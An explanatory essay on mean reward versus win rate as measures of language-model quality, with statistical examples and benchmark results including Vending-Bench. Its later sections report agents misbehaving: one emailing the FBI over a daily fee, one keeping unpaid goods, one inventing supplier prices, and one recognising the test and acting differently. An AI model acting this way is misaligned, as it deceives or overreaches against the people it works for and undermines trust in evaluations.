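# Mean reward versus win rate as measures of model quality

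## What mean reward and win rate measure

Mean reward and win rate are the two usual ways of summarizing a language model's quality in one number. The mean reward is the average score of the model's outputs. The win rate is the chance that one of its outputs beats an output from another model. The two measures rank many pairs of models in the same order, but their rankings can differ.

Suppose two models answer the same prompt and their outputs are scored from 0 to 10. Model A always scores 6. Model B scores 7 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, so its mean is 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.9, which is 1.1 points below A's. But B wins 70% of head-to-head comparisons, because 7 beats 6. Win rate counts B's six-point losses the same as one-point losses. The two measures would still disagree with more samples, since both numbers are exact.

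### Why scores vary

A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network uses the prompt and the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one at random. This repeats until the sampler draws a token that marks the end. Because the draws are random, two identical copies of a model can answer the same question differently, one correctly and the other incorrectly (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis et al., 2025, *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*). A model therefore has a distribution of scores on a given prompt, called its output distribution.

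The score, also called the reward, is a number given to the finished output. An automatic check, such as a set of software tests, gives 0 or 1. A judge, now often another language model with a marking scheme, might give a mark out of 10. A reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, gives a number on its own scale. Sometimes the score is a count of a real outcome, such as money earned.

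Scores spread out for three reasons: the sampling just described, the choice of prompts, and the judge. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, write each score as a sum:

score = model's average + prompt effect + sampling effect + judge's offset + residual

In one experiment, five models each answered the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench, a chat benchmark scored from 1 to 10, ten times, and the same five models scored every answer. Depending on the model, the variance was 0.39 to 1.53 between prompts, roughly zero to 0.27 from resampling, and 0.34 to 0.95 between judges. Adding prompts averages out the first two but not the third, because a judge's bias carries over to every question. With one answer per question and a single judge, the judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the benchmark score. That figure somewhat overstates the risk to rankings, since a judge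 that scores every model a point too high doesn't change their order. But the judges' biases did vary between models. Three different models ranked first depending on which of the five was the judge, and Qwen 2.5 7B, which ranked last by the panel's average, tied for first under its own scoring.

The share of score variance that comes from sampling depends on what is scored. On creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10.56% of the variance in originality and 33.70% of the variance in fluency (the quantity of output) to repeated sampling from one model. The share also depends on whether two models are compared on the same questions. A hard question lowers both models' scores, so most of the prompt effect cancels in the comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that the remaining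 noise typically comes more from sampling than from the questions.

Judges are also inconsistent from one run to the next. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, fixed the judge's version, set its temperature (which controls randomness) to zero, and ran every comparison ten times. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro still flipped its verdicts at a rate of 4.9%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.13%. Scores for single outputs can be less stable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of their variance to noise within the same question. This kind of spread is measurement error. The other two kinds come from the model and its tasks, and a measure of quality has to summarise them.

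### The measures defined

Let X be the score of an output from model A, and Y the score of an output from model B on the same prompt, drawn independently. The margin of A over B is X − Y.

The **mean reward** of A is E[X], the expected score. Testers estimate it by averaging scores over sampled outputs and then over prompts. When scores are 0 or 1, it is the accuracy.

The **hard win rate** counts a tie as half a win, in the form that Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use:

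hard win rate of A over B = P(X > Y) + ½ P(X = Y)

In the opening example, A's margin over B is −1 with probability 0.7 and +6 with probability 0.3. The average margin is +1.1, which is the difference between the two mean rewards. The margin is positive 30% of the time, so A's hard win rate is 30%. Both measures are calculated from the same margin, but the hard win rate uses only its sign.

The rule for counting ties can change a win rate substantially. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge with about 20 score levels gave identical scores to 66.5% of pairs, while the reference scores tied on only 16.1%. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's test on workplace tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare models' work with a human expert's. They reported 47.6% for the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, counting every tie as a full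 success. Epoch AI notes that the public GDPval leaderboard gives both a win rate and a rate of wins plus ties. A model that tied every comparison would get 0% if only wins counted, 100% if ties counted as wins, and 50%, level with its rival, if ties counted as half.

A win rate, unlike mean reward, also requires a fixed opponent, called the **anchor**. The anchor is the human expert in GDPval, and an early version of GPT-4 in Arena-Hard and in AlpacaEval 2, another test of open-ended answers. The choice of anchor can change which model ranks higher. Against an anchor that always scores 5, model A wins every time and model B wins 70% of the time. If the anchor always scores 6.5 instead, A never wins and B still wins 70% of the time.

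The **soft win rate** is for judges, or crowds of people, whose preference is a matter of probability. Write p(a, b) for the probability that the judge prefers output a to output b. Then

soft win rate of A over B = E[p(a, b)]

where the average runs over prompts and over outputs of both models. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, build their account of preference learning on this quantity. It needs no numerical scores at all, only choices, and *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) makes the related point that one can estimate it without assuming that any score lies behind the choices.

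X and Y are defined as independent draws, which affects the win rate but not the difference in mean scores. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had models share the same random numbers while sampling, so that no model had better luck than another. The differences between mean scores did not change, because the average of X − Y is the same however the outputs are paired. Win rates can change, because the chance that X exceeds Y depends on which outputs are paired. The researchers prove that with more than two models, even the ranking by win rate can change, no matter how many samples are taken.

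Statisticians have known the hard win rate for decades as the quantity estimated by the Mann-Whitney statistic. The test compares every score in one group with every score in the other, counting 1 for a win and ½ for a tie. Long, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) explain in *Longitudinal Extension of the Win Odds for Ordinal Repeated Measurements* that dividing the total by the number of pairs gives an unbiased estimate of P(X > Y) + ½ P(X = Y). They caution that a value of one half does not mean that the two groups are alike. For example, a model that always scores 5 has a win rate of one half against a model that scores 0 or 10 with equal probability.

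Medical researchers often call the win rate the "win probability" and report it beside the mean. In *Methods for Addressing Missing Patient-Reported Outcome Data in Longitudinal Clinical Trials*, Zdunek, Zou and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a trial of more frequent dialysis. The treatment raised the average physical health score by 3.04 points, and a treated patient had a 0.59 chance of a better score than an untreated one. Unlike such trials, tests of language models compare scores within each prompt and then average over prompts, because pooling all the scores would compare one model's answer to an easy question with its rival's answer to a hard one.

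### From choices to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

For essays, advice or conversation there is usually no answer key, and what developers collect is choices: a person sees two outputs and picks one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as a three-step process, developers first train a model to follow instructions, then gather such preferences to train a reward model, and then optimise the language model for the reward model's scores. To get from choices to scores they need an assumption, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every output a a hidden score r(a) and sets

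P(judge prefers a to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. A margin of 0 gives a 50% chance, a margin of 1 gives 73%, a margin of 2 gives 88%, and a margin of 6 gives 99.8%. The chance depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it, and the zero point is arbitrary. A mean reward of 3.2 has no meaning on its own and can't be compared with a 3.2 from a different reward model.

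The reward model itself is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number in place of token probabilities. The training data are prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected output. For every pair the network scores both, and training adjusts its weights to lower the average of the following loss, which *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) gives in its standard form:

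loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen output is ahead by 2, and 2.13 when it is behind by 2, so the pairs that the network ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on training. This is maximum likelihood estimation, which looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. People supply only the choices, and the sizes of the gaps between scores depend on both the pattern of those choices and the logistic curve.

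According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Bradley-Terry model assumes that preferences are transitive (whoever prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c), that a single score for each option captures them, that only the difference between scores matters, and that choices are independent across pairs, with no effects specific to individual annotators. The book adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. They are also stricter than they sound: Zhang and Ranganath calculate that if people prefer a to b with probability 0.6 and b to c with probability 0.7, the model requires them to prefer a to c with probability 0.778.

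When the assumption does hold, the log-odds of a preference, log(p / (1 − p)), equal r(a) − r(b). Averaged over outputs, they equal A's mean reward minus B's. The difference in mean reward is therefore an average of log-odds, while the soft win rate is an average of probabilities. Log-odds have no upper limit, but a probability can't exceed 1, so a huge margin adds much more than a comfortable one to the first average and only slightly more to the second.

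In the opening example, the scale of the scores determines which model has the higher soft win rate. If we treat the scores as Bradley-Terry scores, B's soft win rate over A is 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.002, or about 0.51, compared with a hard win rate of 0.70. Halving all the scores, which amounts to a less decisive judge, lowers B's soft win rate to 0.45. This puts A ahead, as it is on the mean, though the hard win rate is unchanged.

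### Who reports which

Training curves show mean reward. The *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used training library from Hugging Face, lists mean reward among the metrics the trainer logs, along with the standard deviation of rewards within groups of outputs to the same prompt.

On tasks with a checkable answer, evaluators usually report mean accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, in the version current in November 2026, has models attempt several of its coding and science tests three or five times and reports the share of attempts that succeed, though for one data-analysis test all five attempts must succeed. For open-ended work, the company uses comparisons. In its variant of GDPval, a panel of judges chooses between two models' work, and the choices are converted into Elo ratings, as in chess, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600. The company's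 headline index averages the accuracies with a rescaled Elo rating from another office-work test. Arena's *FAQ* describes a ranking based entirely on comparisons, with a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the votes of the site's users.

Some papers report both numbers, and it is useful to check how they calculated the win rate. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) reports mean reward and win rate before and after training, but it calculates the win rate from the means and standard deviations, using a formula that is correct if scores are normally distributed. This formula always gives the model with the higher mean a win rate above one half, so the two measures could not have favored different models. In the opening example, it would give B a win rate of 37% instead of the true 70%.

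These habits mostly follow from the data each setting produces, and they leave open which number should be used to rank models when the two conflict. One view favours the mean because it reflects how much better or worse an output is. Another favours the win rate because comparisons are what people actually supply. A third holds that either number discards too much, and that testers should publish the whole distribution.

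## When the two measures agree and when they disagree

People who prefer mean reward and people who prefer win rate agree that the mathematical difference between the two measures depends on the shape of the distribution of the margin X − Y.

### The average margin and the median margin

Model A has the higher mean reward when its average margin over B is above zero. If there are no ties, A's hard win rate is above one half when its median margin is above zero. *Adjusted Win Ratio with Stratification* (2019) gives the boundary case, where a win probability of one half is the same as a median difference of zero. With frequent ties, the median can be zero even when one model wins more often than it loses.

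The two measures therefore rank a pair of models in opposite orders when zero falls between the mean and the median of the margin. In the opening example, A's margin over B has a median of −1 and a mean of +1.1. The mean and median of a symmetric margin are equal, so the rankings can be opposite only if the margin is skewed. Skew doesn't guarantee a reversal, however. If A always scored 8 instead of 6, every margin would be two points higher and A would lead on both measures, even though the distribution would be just as skewed.

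A model can have the higher median score and still win less than half the time, because the median of the differences need not equal the difference of the medians. Suppose model C scores 5 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and model D scores 4 with probability 0.6 and 10 otherwise. C has the higher median, 5 against 4, but it wins only when it scores 5 and D scores 4, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. *The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Procedure Fails as a Test of Medians* collects examples of this kind, some of them from real data. Comparing medians is a separate criterion that people do use. *Comparing Two Samples Through Stochastic Dominance* (2022) describes the mean and the median as the two usual ways to choose between random quantities.

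### Scores for which the two must agree

Start with a single prompt and a pass-or-fail check. Let A pass with probability p and B with probability q. A wins outright when A passes and B fails, and the two tie when both pass or both fail. Counting half of the ties as wins gives

A's hard win rate = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + ½(p − q)

When outputs are graded pass or fail and ties count as half a win, a model's win rate against another is 50% plus half the difference between its pass rate and the other's. A model that passes 80% of the time therefore has a win rate of 55% against one that passes 70% of the time. Demler and Demler (2023) derive the same formula in *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio*, and Sriraman and Block note that expected reward and win rate coincide up to a constant factor when rewards are binary. This is because the difference between two binary rewards can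 only be −1, 0 or 1, so keeping only its sign loses no information. For the same reason, the formula still holds when results are averaged over prompts, and it holds however testers pair the outputs.

The two measures can disagree if a task allows even one mark between zero and full credit. Suppose a task gives half credit, model C gets full marks 65% of the time and zero otherwise, and model D gets full marks 40% of the time and half marks otherwise. D has the higher mean, 0.70 to C's 0.65. But C beats D with probability 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39 and ties with probability 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.26, so C's win rate is 52% if ties count as half a win.

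With richer scores, the two measures still agree if model A stochastically dominates model B, meaning that A is at least as likely as B to score above any given threshold. For scores that start at zero, the mean equals the area under the curve that plots the chance of scoring above each threshold, so A's mean is at least as high as B's. For the win rate, suppose B's output has scored y. A's chance of beating y, with a tie counted as half, is at least as high as the chance that a fresh output from B would beat it. Averaged over all values of y, B's chance is one half, because it is B's win rate against itself, so A's win rate is at least one half.

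Dominance covers the case where one model's scores have the same distribution as the other's, shifted up by a constant. The distribution can be however skewed, because the skew cancels in the margin between the two models' scores. *Theoretical Analysis of Explicit Averaging and Novel Sign Averaging in Comparison-Based Search* (2024) uses this in a proof, where the difference between two independent noise terms with the same distribution is symmetric around zero.

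The proof relies on independent draws. *Sklar's Theorem in an Imprecise Setting* (2016) lists independence among the conditions that make dominance imply a win rate of at least one half, and notes that the implication fails in general. Nor does a win rate of at least one half imply dominance. In the opening example, B wins 70% of comparisons without dominating A, because B is less likely to score above 5. *Invariant measures of disagreement with stochastic dominance* (2018) calls a win rate of at least one half "stochastic precedence" and judges it too loose a condition to describe dominance.

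The two measures also agree when both models' scores are symmetric. Suppose A's scores are symmetric around a and B's around b, with independent draws. Flipping A's scores around a and B's around b leaves both distributions unchanged, but it turns a margin some distance above a − b into one the same distance below it. The margin is therefore symmetric around a − b, which is its median and also its mean, if it has one. The win rate then can't favour the model with the lower mean, though it can be exactly one half when the means differ. Demler and Demler list the normal, uniform, logistic and Cauchy distributions among the symmetric ones, though the Cauchy's tails are so heavy that it has no mean to compare.

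For normal distributions there is an exact formula. The margin is itself normal, its mean is the difference of the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances, so

A's hard win rate = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The win rate is above one half exactly when A's mean is higher. How far above depends on the spread of the scores, so a one-point lead can mean a 51% win rate or a 99% one. When both models have the same standard deviation, leads of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations correspond, as Zdunek and colleagues report, to win rates of 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71.

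*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* calculates its win rates with this formula, so they can't disagree with its mean rewards. In one of its fifteen training runs, a model with about 400 million parameters learned to write short stories. Its mean reward rose by 1.355, and the standard deviation was 4.14 before training and 3.48 after. With these values, the formula gives a win rate of 59.9%.

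### Clusters, long tails and hidden failures

People sometimes blame disagreements on scores that split into two clusters. Two clusters of equal weight, mirror images of each other, are symmetric, so they can't reverse the order against a symmetric rival. The trouble starts when one cluster is larger. Let B score h with probability s and l otherwise, and let A always score c, somewhere between l and h. Then

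- B wins most comparisons if s > ½
- B has the higher mean if s > (c − l) / (h − l)

In the opening example, h is 7, l is 0 and c is 6, so the second threshold is 6/7, or about 86%. For any success rate between 50% and 86%, B wins most comparisons but has the lower mean. With a success rate of 90%, B would lead on both measures. If A's steady score were exactly halfway between B's clusters, the two thresholds would be equal and the measures would never disagree.

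In that example the mean favours the steady model and the win rate favours the one that sometimes fails badly. The reverse can also happen. Suppose A always scores 5, and B scores 4 with probability 0.9 and 40 with probability 0.1. B has the higher mean, 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 40 = 7.6, but A wins 90% of comparisons. Any top score above 14 would give B the higher mean, and raising it further would not change the win rate. Neither measure is always more cautious than the other, because rare extreme scores, whether good or bad, hardly affect the win rate.

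Heavy-tailed scores produce the same conflict without any artificial jump. Suppose two models earn money on freelance tasks, and the logarithm of each model's earnings is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Model A has a median of $100 and a σ of 0.5, while model B has a median of $80 and a σ of 1.5. Mean earnings are the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), which is $113 for A and $246 for B. Demler and Demler point out that applying the same increasing function to all scores doesn't change which is larger, so we can calculate the win rate from log earnings. The normal formula gives A a win rate of 56%. A would also have the higher mean if log earnings were used as the score.

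The two measures can also agree that two models are equal when one is much less reliable. Suppose model A always scores 6, and model B scores 10 or 2 equally often. The means are equal and the win rate is 50%, but for someone who needs a score of at least 5, A never fails and B fails half the time. If A always scored 9 instead, its mean would be three points higher than B's, but the win rate would still be 50%, because A would still lose whenever B scored 10.

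### How far apart they can be

If scores lie on a fixed scale, the win rate limits how far behind the winner can be on the mean. Take scores between 0 and 1, no ties, and a win rate of w for A. When A wins, the margin is above 0 and at most 1. When A loses, it is below 0 and at least −1. Since

average margin = w × (average margin in wins) + (1 − w) × (average margin in losses)

the average margin must lie between −(1 − w) and w.

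The range can't be narrowed. Suppose A scores 1 with probability w and 0 otherwise. If its rival always scores 0.999, A wins by 0.001 and loses by 0.999, so its average margin is w − 0.999, just above the lower limit. If the rival always scores 0.001, the average margin is w − 0.001, just below the upper limit. Ties move each end of the range inward by half the tie rate.

On a ten-point scale, a model with a win rate of 70% could be up to 3 points behind on the mean or up to 7 ahead. B in the opening example is 1.1 behind. A mean lead of more than half the scale guarantees a majority of wins, because the average winning margin can't exceed w. No win rate below 100% guarantees a higher mean, but a very high win rate does limit how far behind a model can be. A model that wins 99% of comparisons can't trail by more than one hundredth of the scale.

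Scores without a ceiling have no such limit. If B's rare score in the heavy-tailed example were 400 instead of 40, B's mean would be 43.6 and A would still win 90% of the time. Reward-model scores and money earned have no ceiling, at least in principle.

A different limit applies to any margin with a finite standard deviation, whether or not the scale has a ceiling. The median is the point with the smallest average distance to all the values, so for a margin M

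|mean − median| ≤ average of |M − median| ≤ average of |M − mean| ≤ standard deviation

If A's average margin is more than one standard deviation above zero, the median must therefore be above zero too, and A wins most comparisons. Many real comparisons fall well short of that. In the short-story run described above, the gain of 1.355 is a quarter of the margin's standard deviation, which is about 5.4 if the two models' scores are independent. We can't tell which version wins more often from the means and standard deviations alone, without also assuming that the margin is normally distributed.

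### The soft win rate

The soft win rate falls between the mean and the hard win rate in how it treats the size of a margin. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of z adds σ(z) to the average. Near zero the logistic curve is almost a straight line, σ(z) ≈ ½ + z/4, so when all the margins are small

soft win rate of A over B ≈ ½ + ¼ × (mean of A − mean of B)

and the order is that of the means, unless they are almost equal. For large margins the curve is nearly flat, so a loss by 6 counts about the same as a loss by 60, as it would in the hard win rate.

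Halving all the scores in the opening example was enough to put A ahead on the soft win rate. A wider range of multipliers shows where the lead changes hands:

| Scores multiplied by | B's soft win rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.4% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% |
| 1 | 51.2% |
| 2 | 61.7% |
| 5 | 69.5% |

The model with the higher soft win rate changes from A, which also has the higher mean, to B when the scores are multiplied by about 0.91. As the factor increases further, B's soft win rate rises towards its hard win rate of 70%. Dividing the scores by 10 also reverses the result in the heavy-tailed example, where A's soft win rate drops from 66% to 48%. None of these multiplications changes the order of the means or the hard win rate. A scale fitted to a judge's choices isn't arbitrary, because it reflects how decisive the judge is. Two judges can therefore agree on the order of every pair of outputs but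 disagree about which model has the higher soft win rate, just because one judge is more hesitant.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) puts a number on the possible loss in mean score. It takes scores between 0 and 1, multiplies them by a scale β, and traps the logistic curve between two straight lines. One is the tangent at zero, with slope ¼. The other runs from the centre of the curve to the end of the range, and its slope is

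ℓ = (σ(β) − ½) / β

which shrinks as β grows and the curve flattens. The paper's lemma averages over people who value the same two options differently, but the steps also work for an average over sampled outputs. One consequence is that a model with a soft win rate above one half must have a mean of more than 4ℓ times its rival's. With β = 1, that is 92% of the rival's mean, so the soft win rate can't go far wrong by the standard of the mean. With β = 10 the guarantee drops to 20%.

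The soft win rate can also disagree with both mean reward and the hard win rate about which model is better. Suppose A beats B by 0.1 in 60% of comparisons, loses by 3 in 38%, and wins by 100 in the remaining 2%. A leads by 0.92 on mean reward and has a hard win rate of 62%, but its soft win rate is only 35%. The soft win rate counts the narrow wins as little more than ties, the clear losses almost in full, and each enormous win as at most 1.

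### Which outputs to compare

The results for dominance and symmetry apply to independent outputs on one prompt. A benchmark averages over many prompts, and that can add skew that no single prompt has. Take three prompts on which each model always gets the same score:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Model B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

If the outputs are deterministic, the mean and the win rate agree on each prompt about which model is better. Over the whole set, A wins two of the three comparisons, but B has the higher mean because its one win is by five points.

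If the tester instead ignores the prompts and compares every score of A with every score of B, A wins only three of the nine pairs: 3 beats 2, and 5 beats 2 and 4. A's win rate falls from 2/3 to 1/3, but the difference in means is −1 either way. This reversal in win rate is called Hand's paradox, after the statistician David Hand, who described it in 1992. Eckles (2023), in *confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority*, recounts Hand's own example, which also has three pairs of numbers and the same two win rates. The paradox also shows why dominance guarantees a win rate of at least 1/2 only when the draws are independent. B's scores of 2, 4 and 6 dominate A's 1, 3 and 5, but B loses most of the same-prompt comparisons.

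*On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine* (Greenland, Fay and colleagues, 2020) works through the same six numbers as outcomes of a medical treatment, keeping both sets of outcomes fixed and varying only which belong to the same patient. In the table's terms, A's same-prompt win rate is 1/3 if the scores are unrelated, 0 if A is exactly one point worse on every prompt, and 2/3 in the arrangement above. Someone who sees only the two pooled distributions can't tell these cases apart. Even if both sets of scores are normal with equal variance, a reversal is possible for any pooled win rate between 17% and 83%, provided the scores are linked in an unusual enough way.

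The paradox arises only when the advantage of one model or treatment over another varies from case to case. Even and Josse (2025), in *Rethinking the Win Ratio*, consider a treatment that helps most patients a little and badly harms a minority who would have done best without it. If the minority is a share α of the population, the chance that a treated patient does better than a similar untreated one is 1 − α. Against an untreated patient drawn at random, the chance is (1 − α)². When the minority is between 29% and 50%, the first probability is above one half and the second is below. The choice of comparison can matter in practice. In CRASH-3, a trial with more than 12,000 brain-injury patients, the traditional comparisons gave no significant result, but the paper's method, which compares patients with the same characteristics, did.

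A patient cannot both take a treatment and go without it, so medical researchers have to compare similar patients. *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (2025) says that the same-patient win ratio is easy to interpret but cannot be identified from the data, while the win ratio across patients can be estimated but has doubtful meaning for any one patient. Two language models, however, can answer the same prompt. Testers can accidentally lose this advantage if they ignore the pairing when they analyze the scores. The normal formula in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* computes the variance of each model's scores over 200 prompts and adds the two variances, as though the scores were unrelated. It therefore estimates the pooled win rate, even though both versions of each model answered the same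 prompts.

A similar choice arises when a benchmark has more prompts on some subjects than on others, such as a thousand on coding and twenty on law. The tester must decide whether to count every prompt equally or every subject equally. Lee, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Winning?*, construct a trial in which hospitals or similar groups range from 20 to 1,000 patients, and the treatment helps in the large groups and harms in the small ones. Counting every pair of patients equally gives 2.24 wins per loss, but counting every pair of groups equally gives 0.88, which reverses the verdict. Reweighting can also change the mean when the gap between the models differs by subject. But Lee and colleagues find that their win statistics shift modestly even when only the baseline outcomes depend on group size, which normally doesn't affect a difference in means. Comparing outputs only within a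 prompt removes this sensitivity, because the overall win rate is then a plain average of the win rates on each prompt.

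## The case for ranking by mean score

When mean reward and win rate rank two models differently, people who favour the mean can appeal to a theorem about choices between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A language model's output distribution is a lottery in this sense, because each request draws one output from it. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet four conditions ranks lotteries by the mean of some number attached to each outcome, which economists call its utility.

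### The expected-utility argument

The four conditions, or axioms, are:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, mixing both with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the first mixture better.

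In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage reached a similar result without assuming known probabilities. He derived both probabilities and utilities from a person's choices. In place of independence he used the "sure-thing principle": if two options have the same result in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them.

If a model's score measures utility, the theorem implies that we should rank models by mean score. Ranking them by who wins most head-to-head comparisons breaks two of the axioms, one of which is transitivity. Suppose model C always scores 3, model D scores 4 with probability 0.6 and 1 otherwise, and model E scores 5 with probability 0.4 and 2 otherwise. D beats C 60% of the time, E beats D 64% of the time, and C beats E 60% of the time, so the comparisons form a cycle. Mean scores can't form a cycle because they are numbers. Here the means are 3.2 for E,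 3 for C and 2.8 for D.

The other axiom is independence. In the opening example, where A always scores 6 and B scores 7 or 0, suppose a router sends a random half of each model's requests to the same backup model, which always scores 5. A's lead on the mean halves, from 1.1 to 0.55, but the ranking by win rate reverses. B alone beats A 70% of the time, while A with the backup has a 52.5% win rate against B with the backup. A win rate against one fixed anchor satisfies both axioms, because it is the mean of a transformed score.

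The mean also predicts the total over many uses. B wins most single comparisons with A, but over two outputs from each, A has the higher total 51% of the time, because B can only beat 12 by scoring 7 twice. Over 100 outputs, B would need at least 86 successes to beat A's total of 600, which happens less than once in a thousand tries. As the number of outputs grows, the model with the higher mean almost always has the higher total, if the outputs are independent and their scores have a finite variance. The total matters to a user only if value adds up across outputs, so that two mediocre answers can make up for one bad one.

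### Agents that earn money

Money is the clearest example of a score that can be added up. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, ordered stock from wholesalers by email, and set prices. A simple economic model calculated sales from the prices, the season, the weather and the day of the week. The score was the agent's final net worth, including unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model did the task five times, and one person did it once.

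| | Mean net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more on average than o3-mini, but it increased its net worth in only three of five runs, compared with four for o3-mini. In its shortest run, it sold nothing. It tried to restock the machine before a delivery had arrived, declared the business closed, and emailed the FBI to report the daily fee as a crime. The run lost only $24 because it ended early, with most of the starting money unspent. Gains had no such limit, so one good run could outweigh several bad ones.

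Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within days without a sale, so they must have ended between $476 and $500. The average was $572, so the fifth run must have ended at roughly $860 to $955. An owner who had kept the $500 in the bank would have beaten the agent in four of the five runs, but the agent did better on average.

*Vending-Bench 2*, a newer version from Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and refund demands. It scores models only on their final bank balance. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 ± $1,074 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 ± $2,094. Assuming normal distributions, Astra's win rate over Opus 5 is about 97% if the ± figures are standard deviations between runs. If they are standard errors of the means, the runs are more than twice as spread out,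 and the win rate is about 80%.

Because the mean is in dollars, an owner can compare it with other amounts of money. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 a year, about four times Astra's average. An owner can also subtract costs from the mean, which isn't possible with a win rate alone. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 over six runs, about $1,090 less than Astra. But a simulated year cost $104 in API fees with Sol and $810 with Astra, so Astra's lead after fees is only about $380.

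A model's mean score can be calculated without a rival, but a rival can still affect the results. When run alone, Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235. In four games where these two and GPT-6 Sol ran machines at the same location, Opus 5.5 finished slightly ahead of Grok 4.7, with $8,094 to $7,930. The solo mean is relevant only to an owner whose machine has no such competition.

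The bank balance also leaves out things an owner may care about. In these runs, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Opus 5.5 invented a previous supplier's prices to get a discount. The agents may also behave differently with a real machine. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation, recalled details of the benchmark's paper, and placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. It ranked 12th. A win rate calculated from the same balances would have the same problems, but the argument for the mean depends more on the score measuring value.

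Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* avoids the simulation by using real money. As Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes, three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. All 15 lost money:

| | Profit of each business | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | −$18, −$30, −$64, −$81, −$254 | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | −$95, −$104, −$134, −$177, −$503 | −$203 |
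| Gemini 4 Neon | −$130, −$265, −$273, −$303, −$311 | −$256 |

If we compare every business of one model with every business of another, Astra beats Claude 84% of the time and Neon 96% of the time, and Claude beats Neon 72% of the time. These win rates put the models in the same order as their means. But half of Claude's total loss came from one business, which sold funeral programmes. If that business had lost $773 instead of $503, Claude would have come last on the mean, but its win rate over Neon would still be 72%.

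The means are also negative, which shows that an owner would have done better by leaving the money alone. The three win rates don't show this. Astra won on both measures but sold nothing, while Claude made 11 of the 12 sales. Each model ran five businesses over 77 hours, so these numbers are a poor guide to how the models would do over a year.

Mean profit is close to all that matters to an owner with hundreds of vending machines, because good and bad years largely cancel out, but risk also matters to an owner with one machine and little savings. Suppose agent P always makes $2,000, and agent Q either makes $8,000 or loses $3,000, with equal probability. Q's mean is higher, at $2,500. If utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, a common assumption under which each doubling is worth the same, an owner with savings of $100,000 should pick Q. An owner with $4,000 should pick P, because Q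 is only as good for them as having about $3,460 for certain, which is less than they have now.

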